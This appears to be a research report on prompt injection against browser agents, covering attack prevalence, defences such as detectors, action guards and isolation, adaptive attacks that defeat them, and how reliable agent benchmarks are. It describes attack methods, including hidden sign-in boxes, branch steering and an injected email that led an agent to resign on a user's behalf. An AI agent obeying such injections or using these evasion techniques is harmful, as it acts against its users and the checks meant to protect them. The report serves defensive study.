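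Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four text formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the clues that a passage was hidden. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it. None of the runs used a screenshot or a complete browser agent, and adding nonsense to a summary doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

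Google scanned several editions of the same web archive and published its results in April 2026. The injections it found were mostly pranks or attempts to promote businesses or keep AI systems away. The few meant to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts.

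Neither study covers injections inside images. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and the scans could miss injections that a site shows only to visitors that appear to be AI agents. The counts are also getting old, since Zscaler's findings came after the last of these scans. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injection attacks on agents.

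### Whether anyone has lost money or data

Zscaler, Google, and Khodayari and colleagues do not identify anyone who lost money or data because a browser agent obeyed a live page. The closest case is the payment scam, whose cryptocurrency wallet had received money. But the payments were larger than the sum the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a human programmer rather than an agent.

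Zscaler's report documents payments only by its test agent, which had no real money to lose. An AI-generated summary in the incident database behind OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the two campaigns caused financial losses, which this evidence does not support.

The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that there are none, because successful attacks could be hard to detect. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggests that the scammers may keep their prices low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A user who notices an unexplained $3 charge would need the agent's record of the task to trace it to a web page.

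## Defences against injection and what they cost

A developer can try to stop an attack like the Lisbon sign-in box at several points. They can train the model to ignore the box and add a reminder to its instructions. A detector can scan the page before the model acts on it, and a guard can check the click before the browser carries it out. If the agent has no password and can't open the attacker's site, obeying the box does little harm. Commercial products combine several of these defenses because each uses different information and misses different attacks.

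### Training the model

Training a model to resist injection changes which action it chooses given everything in its input, and adds no checks while the agent works. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content during reinforcement learning and rewards the model for recognizing them and refusing to follow them.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a second model to write injections. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection, several times if necessary. In one attack it found, an email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.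 OpenAI trained the agent on attacks of this kind and released the new version to all Atlas users, but the post gives no attack success rates from before or after the training.

Training doesn't make a hidden link destination visible to a model, and even the most resistant models followed some injections when Anthropic tested them without other safeguards.

### Warnings and examples in the prompt

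The easiest defense to add is a warning in the model's standing instructions, for example to ignore pop-ups or to reject requests that conflict with the user's goal. In-context defense also adds a few worked examples in which an agent reasons about a suspicious page before choosing an action.

Neither method gives the model any new information about the page. The same model that the attack might mislead also has to detect that the warning applies, which is hard when the attack looks like an ordinary sign-in request.

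### Detectors on incoming content

A detector checks whether a page is hostile. WARD, for example, is a small vision-language model that takes the user's task, a screenshot of the page and its HTML as input.

SnapGuard, which Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SnapGuard*, uses only the screenshot. Its first check measures how varied the image is. If ∇x is the change in brightness around a pixel, the score is the variance of the size of that change across the whole screenshot:

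φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

Busy pages score higher than plain ones. Du and colleagues observed that malicious content tends to make screenshots unusually smooth, so SnapGuard raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold. They set the threshold so only a chosen share of harmless screenshots falls below it. The second check inverts very bright areas to bring out faint text, reads the text, and looks for phrases that urge an action.

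In the SnapGuard paper's own tests, SnapGuard had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for a detector based on GPT-4o. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect.) SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per check, while the GPT-4o detector took 14.50. At one check per step, SnapGuard would add about two and a half minutes to an 81-step task.

SnapGuard has no access to the user's request or to link destinations, so it can flag a legitimate page that is sparse or miss a harmful button on a busy one.

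### Checks on proposed actions

An action guard checks whether the agent's next step serves the user's task. DeAction gives a model the current screenshot, the task, a summary of the agent's history and the proposed action. If the action seems unrelated to the task, DeAction blocks it and sends the agent feedback so it can try something else. Because the guard reads the screenshot, a page that misleads the agent can also mislead the guard.

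Google's Chrome browser avoids this by not showing the page to the model that checks the agent's actions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes this separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives only metadata about a proposed action and approves or rejects it. An attacker can't write instructions to the critic on a web page, but the critic also has less information for judging the action. If the hotel agent proposes to press "Continue" on a booking site, the critic has little basis for rejecting it. It is more likely to stop a later step, such as sending bank details to an unrelated site. Parker doesn't report how often the critic succeeds.

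### When the attacker adapts

Zhang and colleagues tested all these kinds of defence, except training, against attackers who know how the defences work. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI (November 2026), uses the ordinary-looking notices described earlier.

In the fixed attack, the researchers tested every defense against the same notices. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the notice for each combination of page and defense. The researchers gave the model a description of the defense, but not its code or weights. After each of its ten tries, they told it what the agent had done and how the defense had responded. The model could change the notice's title, text, button label and background, but not its theme or the button's destination. The researchers then ran the resulting page three more times, which gave 540 runs for each defense and agent design.

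The table shows how often the agent completed the attacker's action before the defense intervened.

| Defense | Hybrid, fixed | Hybrid, adaptive | Screenshot-only, fixed | Screenshot-only, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Three warning prompts | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |
| In-context defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD, smaller version | 88.7% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
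| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Simpler detectors | 89.3% | 94.3–95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9–96.9% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded 91.99% of the time on average against the 11 defenses for hybrid agents, and 91.87% against the 10 for screenshot-only agents. Fixed notices with innocent wording already averaged about 81% and 78%, because most of the defenses hardly reacted to them. The wording therefore contributed more to the attacks' success than the adaptation did. Both versions of WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction had stopped every attack on the hybrid agent that used pop-ups from VPI-Bench, which state the malicious task openly.

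Adapting helped attackers most against the few defenses that had worked. SnapGuard, which flags pages that score below a threshold, owed its early success largely to accident. The hybrid agent's screenshots had uniform borders, which pushed most pages below the threshold. With the screenshot-only agent, SnapGuard flagged the attacker's landing pages because they were nearly empty. The adaptive attacker could put a picture of a busy website behind the form, which probably raised the score.

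DeAction and in-context defense did better against attacks that their designs directly address. DeAction often blocked the hybrid agent from granting permissions unrelated to the task, so adaptive attacks of that type succeeded only 43.3% of the time. In-context defense includes worked examples of an agent refusing to enter login details, and adaptive sign-in attacks on the screenshot-only agent succeeded 46.7% of the time. DeAction may do better in its intended form, because Zhang and colleagues replaced its original guard model with a small one and ended each run at the first block, so the agent could not use the guard's feedback.

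The agent in these tests was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the results don't measure frontier products. Qwen also wrote the adaptive attacks, and a stronger attacker might do better. Pages that had worked against Qwen succeeded on average 84–95% of the time against two other open models behind the same defenses. With most defenses, the success rate against those models was about the same as with no defense.

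### False alarms

A defence's success rate means little without its false alarm rate, because blocking everything would stop every attack. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents on two pages from each of ten sites, one ordinary and one with a cookie banner. DeAction raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the hybrid agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot-only agent. The detectors raised none, although 60 runs without a false alarm can't rule out a rate of almost 5%.

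The researchers also retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. Attacks then succeeded 0% of the time, down from 87.0% against the hybrid agent and 91.5% against the screenshot-only one. But when they replaced the malicious notices with harmless ones, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the hybrid agent and 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% was also measured on fixed notices, and the paper reports no adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

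When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile pages but also flags 1% of harmless ones, about WARD's rate before retraining. For a million pages, the results would be as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

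Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 106. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless pages. Hostile pages may be rarer than this example assumes. Khodayari and colleagues found known injection phrases on about 1 in 87,000 hosts, and if pages were hostile at that rate, only about 1 alarm in 900 would be real.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps in a task. If the detector checks the page at each of 81 steps and its errors are independent, a task with no injection has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm.

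The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In AdaptiveVPI, an alarm ends the run. Anthropic's classifiers adjust the model's behavior when they detect an attack, and the agent can carry on. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it relies more on the model to resist a real attack.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode, the strongest set of safeguards in Anthropic's browser products, combines a detector with an action guard. Probes check incoming content for injections before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls the model proposes.

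Anthropic also ran its July 2026 browser test with auto mode on. In ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. The safeguards account for most of the resistance of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which were easy to attack without them.

Anthropic's original safeguards were much less effective. When the company released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported that attacks on its Chrome extension succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

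The July results don't show how much each of auto mode's two layers, the probes and the action classifier, contributes in the browser. When Anthropic tested the probes alone in other settings, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% on the desktop. This suggests that the action classifier contributes a lot in the browser, unless browser attacks are much easier to detect.

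Two layers of defence are most valuable when they fail on different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, up to 10% do. An ordinary request to sign in could get past both, because neither the page nor the click looks dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues' 92% and Anthropic's zero can both be right, because the two tests differ in almost every respect:

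- *The agent.* Without any defense, Qwen3-VL-8B fell for about nine in ten attacks. Opus 5 fell for 3.7%, so its safeguards had far fewer to catch.
- *The defense.* AdaptiveVPI tested defenses one at a time, and most of them inspect only what comes in. Auto mode also checks what the agent is about to do.
- *The attacker.* Zhang and colleagues' attacker rewrote each notice in response to the defense. Anthropic calls its test adaptive too, but doesn't specify whether the red-teamers could revise an attack after seeing how auto mode responded to it.
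- *The attack.* Every notice in AdaptiveVPI looks ordinary and hides its destination. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its scenarios work this way.

Neither study ran AdaptiveVPI's notices against auto mode, which would be the most informative test. The closest evidence is in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), which ran ten difficult attacks through Anthropic's standard service with its default safety classifiers. Opus 5 resisted all ten. Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, so a good score there doesn't guarantee resistance to this sort of deception.

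Zero broken scenarios out of 129 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios. Anthropic's browser results show the benefit of auto mode but don't include its false alarm rate.

### Limits on data, sites and permissions

Other defences limit the damage if the agent obeys an injected instruction. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes it much harder for an attacker to steal data.

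Logged-out browsing keeps much of the user's private data from the agent. The session has no access to the user's accounts, so an injection can't make the agent read the user's email or post in the user's name. OpenAI recommends this mode for Atlas whenever a task doesn't require an account. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, calls it "very smart", though he is skeptical of browser agents in general. A logged-out agent can compare hotels but can't use the user's member prices. It can still report false information or pick the wrong hotel, and anything private in the request remains exposed.

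For each task, Chrome limits the agent to relevant sites, using a gating function that never receives untrusted web content to decide which origins are relevant. In the full design, the function keeps one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Frames from other origins never reach the model. An agent could also leak data by opening a web address that it has put the data into, so a fixed rule allows only known, public addresses.

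In the Lisbon example, the advertisement with the sign-in box would usually come from an unrelated origin, so the agent would never receive it. If the box got through, Chrome would check the fake sign-in page's origin before letting the agent continue to it. But the first version of this system tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other sites.

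Origin limits can't stop an attack placed on a site the task needs, such as a malicious review on the hotel site or a malicious email in the user's inbox. If the agent needs both the inbox and the hotel site, it can also carry data from one to the other.

Requiring user confirmation limits what an agent can do on its own. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message.

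These prompts work only if they appear at the right time and the user reads them. In October 2025, Willison tried an Atlas feature that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. It didn't trigger on GitHub or a banking site. He also considers it unfair to make users responsible for security decisions. Seip and colleagues argue that people who see many requests start to approve them automatically, although they didn't measure this. The base-rate example makes this plausible, since someone who has dismissed 100 false alarms may well dismiss the next one. A prompt is more useful if it shows something the user can check, such as the address that will receive the password, than if it only asks whether to continue.

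### Planning before reading the page

A more drastic approach keeps untrusted content away from the model that plans the agent's actions. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that call structured tools, uses two models. The planning model reads the user's request and writes the whole task as a program. A quarantined model reads untrusted content, but it can only return values, such as a name or a price. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can change one of these values but can't give the planner instructions. CaMeL also tags every value and checks a policy before each tool call. A policy could forbid sending a document to an address that came from an unknown email.

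This is harder on a screen, because the planner doesn't know what will appear there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches for every situation it could anticipate. At each branch, the quarantined model describes the screen, and a second call answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, which determines what the program does next. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for tasks with structured tools.

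Foerster and colleagues report that this design, CaMeL-CUA, keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld when allowed five attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 automatically graded tasks without isolation. With isolation, the system solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

A fixed plan can still go wrong if the quarantined model gives false answers. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the fake one and ended up on the attacker's site. The researchers' version of CaMeL left out the data policies, which are difficult to apply to clicks, and the extra checks they tried didn't stop every form of the attack. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary,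 Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness. The plan called for an upvote on a forum post, but in four of five runs the attack made the agent downvote another post.

Secure-CUA covers the untrusted parts of each screenshot and writes a new short program for every action. Suppose the user wants to copy a customer review into a product's "Description" field. The program sets the action and the field before any model reads the review, which can supply only the text to type. If the review includes an order to use the "Title" field instead, the agent types that sentence into "Description" with the rest of the review. The model that finds the field also works from the covered screenshot, so the review can't misdirect the click.

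Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, starts with the screen covered and reveals only what its rules identify as trustworthy. Before the agent can act on a value from an untrusted area, the system must check the value against an independent source, such as the user's contact book. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in their tests. Without protection, and with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, the most successful set of attacks worked on 46.2% of tasks in at least one of three runs.

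The following table shows how many harmless tasks each system completed. The first row is the average for three frontier models, and the other two rows are for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Tasks | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA | Secure-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 web tasks (Choudhary and colleagues) | 55.1% | 13.2% | – | 53.6% |
| 99 web tasks (Seip and colleagues) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% | – |
| 36 desktop tasks (Seip and colleagues) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% | – |

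On average, Secure-CUA seems to have almost eliminated the loss of usefulness, but results varied widely. The success rate with Claude Opus 5 fell by 13.4 points on one site, while the rate with Gemini 3.8 Flash rose by 20.4 points on another. Tasks also took about three times as long, although they used only 10.3% more tokens.

A person also had to write rules labeling each site's content as trusted or untrusted. Secure-CUA's guarantee assumes these labels catch everything an attacker controls, and the 6,000 test runs included no attacks. SA-CUA generates its labels automatically, which is more practical for the open web but less precise. On 160 hand-labeled screens, it hid all untrusted free text, but it also hid 62% or 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. It used 7.5 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many when the service could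 reuse the repeated part of the input.

Some tasks don't fit these designs at all. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding and buying a laptop that meets some condition, when only the seller's description shows whether it does. The Lisbon booking has the same problem, because the refund terms come from the hotel.

### Whether injection can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It expected to make attacks harder and more expensive. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

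Willison had made a stronger argument two months earlier, writing that "99% is a failing grade" in application security because a motivated attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1%. The adaptive attacks on SnapGuard illustrate this well.

The Opus 5 results are the best evidence on the other side. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts them with OpenAI's statement but notes that the zero attack success rate depends on auto mode. This is real progress from the end of 2025, when Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for its best model with safeguards and called injection "far from a solved problem". But the tests are different, and zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't answer Willison's objection about attackers who keep searching.

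Part of the disagreement is over whether "solved" means that attacks rarely succeed or that they never do. Layered defenses may make successful attacks rare enough that people aren't put off using browser agents, as they have for spam. Training and detectors can't rule attacks out, because they can always make mistakes. Isolation can guarantee that a page won't add steps to a task, provided the labels are right and the user accepts a less capable agent. No design can guarantee that what a page says is true, so a hotel that lies about its refund policy can deceive any agent that has to rely on the hotel's word, just as it could deceive a person. OpenAI's prediction is therefore probably right for an agent that can visit any site and use all of the user's accounts, but too pessimistic for one with a narrow task and few permissions.

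## What tests of browser agents can and cannot show

OpenAI reported that Operator, its browser agent from early 2025, completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites such as Amazon and Booking.com. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, measured 68.6% for the same product. They work at Emergence AI, which has its own web agent, and they replaced some of the easiest tasks with harder ones, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong. A score depends on the agent, the tasks, the sites, the harness and the grader.

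Other comparisons change fewer things at once. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how two judges graded the same GPT-5 runs on WebVoyager. One passed 90.6% of the runs and the other passed 71.0%. On *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of website copies, GPT-5.5 completed 26.9% of tasks with one harness and 79.7% with another. The same switch lowered the older GPT-4.1's completion rate from 26.4% to 1.0%. A higher step limit can also raise a score by tens of points, as it did on *Odysseys*.

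Results also depend on the scoring rule. On SaaS-Bench, the office-software test by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 3.8% of the 106 tasks but scored 43.9% with partial credit. GPT-5.5 had almost the same partial-credit score (43.8%) but fully solved half as many tasks, a difference of two tasks.

### Live sites and frozen copies

A live site has real advertisements, slow pages and awkward date pickers, but the tester doesn't control it. When *WebHarbor*'s developers tried two live benchmarks, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks obsolete. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a failure on a live site can come from the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limits.

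Akkil and colleagues found that developers have handled such tasks in different ways. The makers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 WebVoyager tasks as "impossible", although many were merely difficult, and reported 89% on the remaining 588. If their agent had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been about 81%. Another developer, Skyvern, changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe so that 4.5 stars or more would do. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed, and the new dates chosen affect the difficulty, because booking a stay several months away takes more clicks in a calendar. Location also matters, since European visitors may have to deal with cookie banners that Americans never see.

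Akkil and colleagues' version sets the dates by formula, for example 20 days after the test, and names the website the agent must use. Testers may rerun a task only if an outside problem, such as a CAPTCHA, caused the failure. Someone also has to keep live tasks up to date. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises regular manual checks of the web addresses and answers its graders rely on, and an archive of every old version.

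Frozen copies of websites avoid most of these problems. *WebHarbor* has 153 of them, built by coding agents and checked by volunteers, and the harness can reset each one between runs. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on the copies than on the corresponding live sites. Their ranking stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. Orchard-4B, a small open model, led GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites and by only 3.8 on the copies. Four agents is a small sample, but the result suggests that frozen sites are more reliable for ranking agents than for measuring the gaps between them.

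Copies of websites also leave things out. *WebHarbor* uses static substitutes for some interactive maps and live tickers, and in a pilot study of 26 copies, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. SaaS-Bench avoids this by hosting fixed versions of real open-source programs, but testers can't do the same with proprietary sites such as Booking.com.

Live sites are also poorly suited to testing whether agents can cope with redesigns. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that major changes to a site usually take a long time, so testers would have to repeat the experiment over that period.

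Even a site on the tester's own machine can change during an experiment. In the bank-balance task, which Saban left out of the main CUA-HandCrafted results, the answer key listed $12,450, but at some point during the experiment the page began to show $8,432.67. Agents that read the page correctly then failed. A later version of the harness reads the correct balance from the page. Storing the site, the task and the answer key under one version number would have made the mismatch easier to catch.

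### How accurate the graders are

A program can grade a run by checking the site's records, for example whether a booking exists for the right nights. On a live site the tester usually can't see those records, so a person or a model has to judge from the screenshots and the agent's answer.

Two projects from 2025 tested how well models judge agents' runs. Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, introduced a judge called WebJudge. According to Rosset and colleagues, WebJudge agreed with human graders 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. AgentRewardBench collected 1,302 runs that experts had labeled. No model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

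Rosset and colleagues have since built a stricter judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria before it sees the run, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and then decides. They compared it with the older judges on 246 human-graded runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model.

| Judge | WebTailBench: failures passed | WebTailBench: successes rejected | Online-Mind2Web: failures passed | Online-Mind2Web: successes rejected |
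|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The new judge rarely passes a failure, but it rejects almost a third of the successes. To see what this does to a score, let s be the true success rate, f the share of failures the judge passes and m the share of successes it rejects. The reported score is

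s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

and the reported gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). With WebJudge's error rates on WebTailBench, agents that truly succeed 40% and 80% of the time would score 40% and 58%. The Universal Verifier would give them 28% and 55%. WebJudge gets the weaker agent exactly right, but only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for both agents, which is doubtful. If the Universal Verifier rejected 32% of GPT-5's successes and passed 1% of its failures, GPT-5's score could not exceed 68%, but it was 71.0% on WebVoyager. Chance may explain part of the gap, but error rates measured on one agent's runs need rechecking on another's.

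Programs that check an agent's work usually agree with people more often than model judges do. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both on 120 software tasks. The program matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95. The program could read the exact state of the application, while the judge had to infer it from what was on screen.

Grading programs can wrongly record a run as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and concluded that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the grader had rejected an acceptable result, such as a correct list of book recommendations in WebArena. In the other seven, the task was impossible. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The review covered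 only recorded failures, so it can't show how often these benchmarks pass runs that should fail.

People also disagree when they review runs. On the 104 runs that two human groups and two models all reviewed, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Clear criteria help reviewers agree. Akkil and colleagues gave each task written rules for what counts as success, and their graders agreed 95.9% of the time.

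A high agreement rate can also mislead when most runs fail. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a model judge that had the correct answers agreed with people on 48 of 50 runs. But people had marked 43 of the 50 as wrong, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with them on 43. Reports should therefore give separate rates for how often the judge accepts failed runs and how often it rejects successful ones, with the number of runs behind each. *ANCHOR* (2026) partly does this by giving an interval for its judge, which agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs (79.0% to 92.2%).

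### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, with one run of each. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do, the standard error of its success rate p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 4.9 percentage points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks.

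Two agents are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, because only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose a second agent completes 66 of the 100. If it solves eight tasks that the first one fails and fails two that the first one solves, its six-point lead has a margin of about six points. If those counts are instead 18 and 12, the lead is still six points but the margin is about 11.

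Running each task several times helps less than it seems to. The uncertainty has two sources: which tasks are in the test, and how each run turns out. If B is the variance in success rates between tasks, W the average variance between runs of the same task, and k the number of runs per task, the standard error becomes

√((B + W/k) / n)

Repeated runs reduce only the second term. A hypothetical agent that always solves 45% of tasks, never solves 25%, and has an even chance on each of the other 30% would solve 60% on average.

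| Test | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 100 tasks, ten runs each | 1,000 | ±8.1 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |

Repeated runs are necessary for measuring consistency with metrics such as pass^k. But ten successful hotel bookings on one site are weak evidence that the agent can renew a library loan. Tasks on the same site also tend to fail for the same reasons, so 100 tasks on five sites provide less information than 100 tasks on 50 sites.

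The standard-error formula breaks down when there are no successes at all, because it gives a margin of zero. The usual alternative is to find the highest true rate p that would still produce zero successes in n attempts with a probability of 2.5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.025

Saban reports zero successes in 140 runs, which gives an upper limit, p, of 2.6%. Including the two successful attacks on the excluded bank task raises the limit to 4.5%. The 2.3% given earlier for Anthropic's zero successes in 129 scenarios uses a different probability, 5%.

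Saban's total of 140 runs combines two models. According to the published counts, 82 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58 used GPT-5.4, so the limits for the individual models are about 4.4% and 6.2%. Forty of the runs used just two tasks. Because the calculation treats every run as an independent sample, it understates the uncertainty about other tasks.

### Measuring security and usefulness together

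An agent that gives up before it reaches an attack will look safe. The attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent reaches the attack) × P(attack succeeds once reached)

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tried to separate how often an agent reaches injected text from how often it obeys that text. In one experiment, the text told a shopping agent to buy the attacker's preferred product. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started on the shop's home page and in 97.2% of runs that started at the injected text. If the agent was equally easy to fool in both cases, it reached the text in about 73% of the runs from the home page. A more capable agent would reach it more often, so the attack success rate could rise even if the agent were no easier to fool.

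Incompetence can also make an agent look vulnerable to attack. In Saban's test, GPT-4o kept clicking the same spot without typing and completed none of its multi-step tasks. One of the six attacks on it counted as a success because GPT-4o obeyed a message telling it to stop, but it would have failed the task anyway.

A test of an agent's security, or of a defense, needs at least three results: how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it completes the task during an attack, and how often the attack succeeds.

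Wang and colleagues classify each run by two of these results.

| | User's task not disrupted | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | Robust behavior | Misaligned disruption |
| Attack succeeds | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |

Some runs go wrong even without an attack, so the researchers also repeated a sample of the tasks on clean pages. Every agent they tested showed more disruption in the attacked runs than in the clean ones.

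### Who is harmed

StakeBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues set in a mock shop, also records whether an attack harms the user, sellers or the platform. A user might lose money or private data, a seller might get a false review or lose an order, and a platform might have its rules bypassed. The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories. They ran the resulting 264 cases three times on each of four systems, which paired two agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

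Attacks placed in the shop's content succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the system. These are older models, so the differences between users and sellers as victims are more informative than the rates. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in only 19% of runs. Attacks on sellers succeeded 57–60% of the time and disrupted the task in 35–39% of runs. A test that checks only whether the agent finished the shopping would miss much of the harm to users.

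A test that checks only whether the customer got the right product could miss harm to other people. In a small experiment with images, an agent had to choose among three packs of Diet Pepsi. The researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of the 15-pack and changed nothing else. The agent then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%, and the 12-pack 20% of the time, down from 70%. The customer still gets Diet Pepsi, but a competing seller could lose most of its sales.

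Wang and colleagues call harm to the platform a nearly universal by-product of the other attacks. That follows largely from their labeling every content-based attack on a user or seller as harming the platform too. StakeBench also counts harms without weighting them by severity, so a leaked address and a distorted rating each count as one success. A company using the results would have to decide how much each harm matters to it.

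GPT-5 assigned the labels, and its labels for attack success matched human labels in 90.7% of the runs that people checked. The results show why a model can't be rated apart from its harness. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse.

### Why fixed attacks lose value

Developers train models to resist known attacks, so the success rate of a fixed set of attacks can fall even if new attacks work as well as ever. Saban suspects that this explains much of the result of zero successful attacks in 140.

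A fixed set of attacks is useful for checking whether a new release has brought back an old weakness. It can't measure the risk from an attacker who writes new ones, which is why AdaptiveVPI rewrote its notices for each defense.

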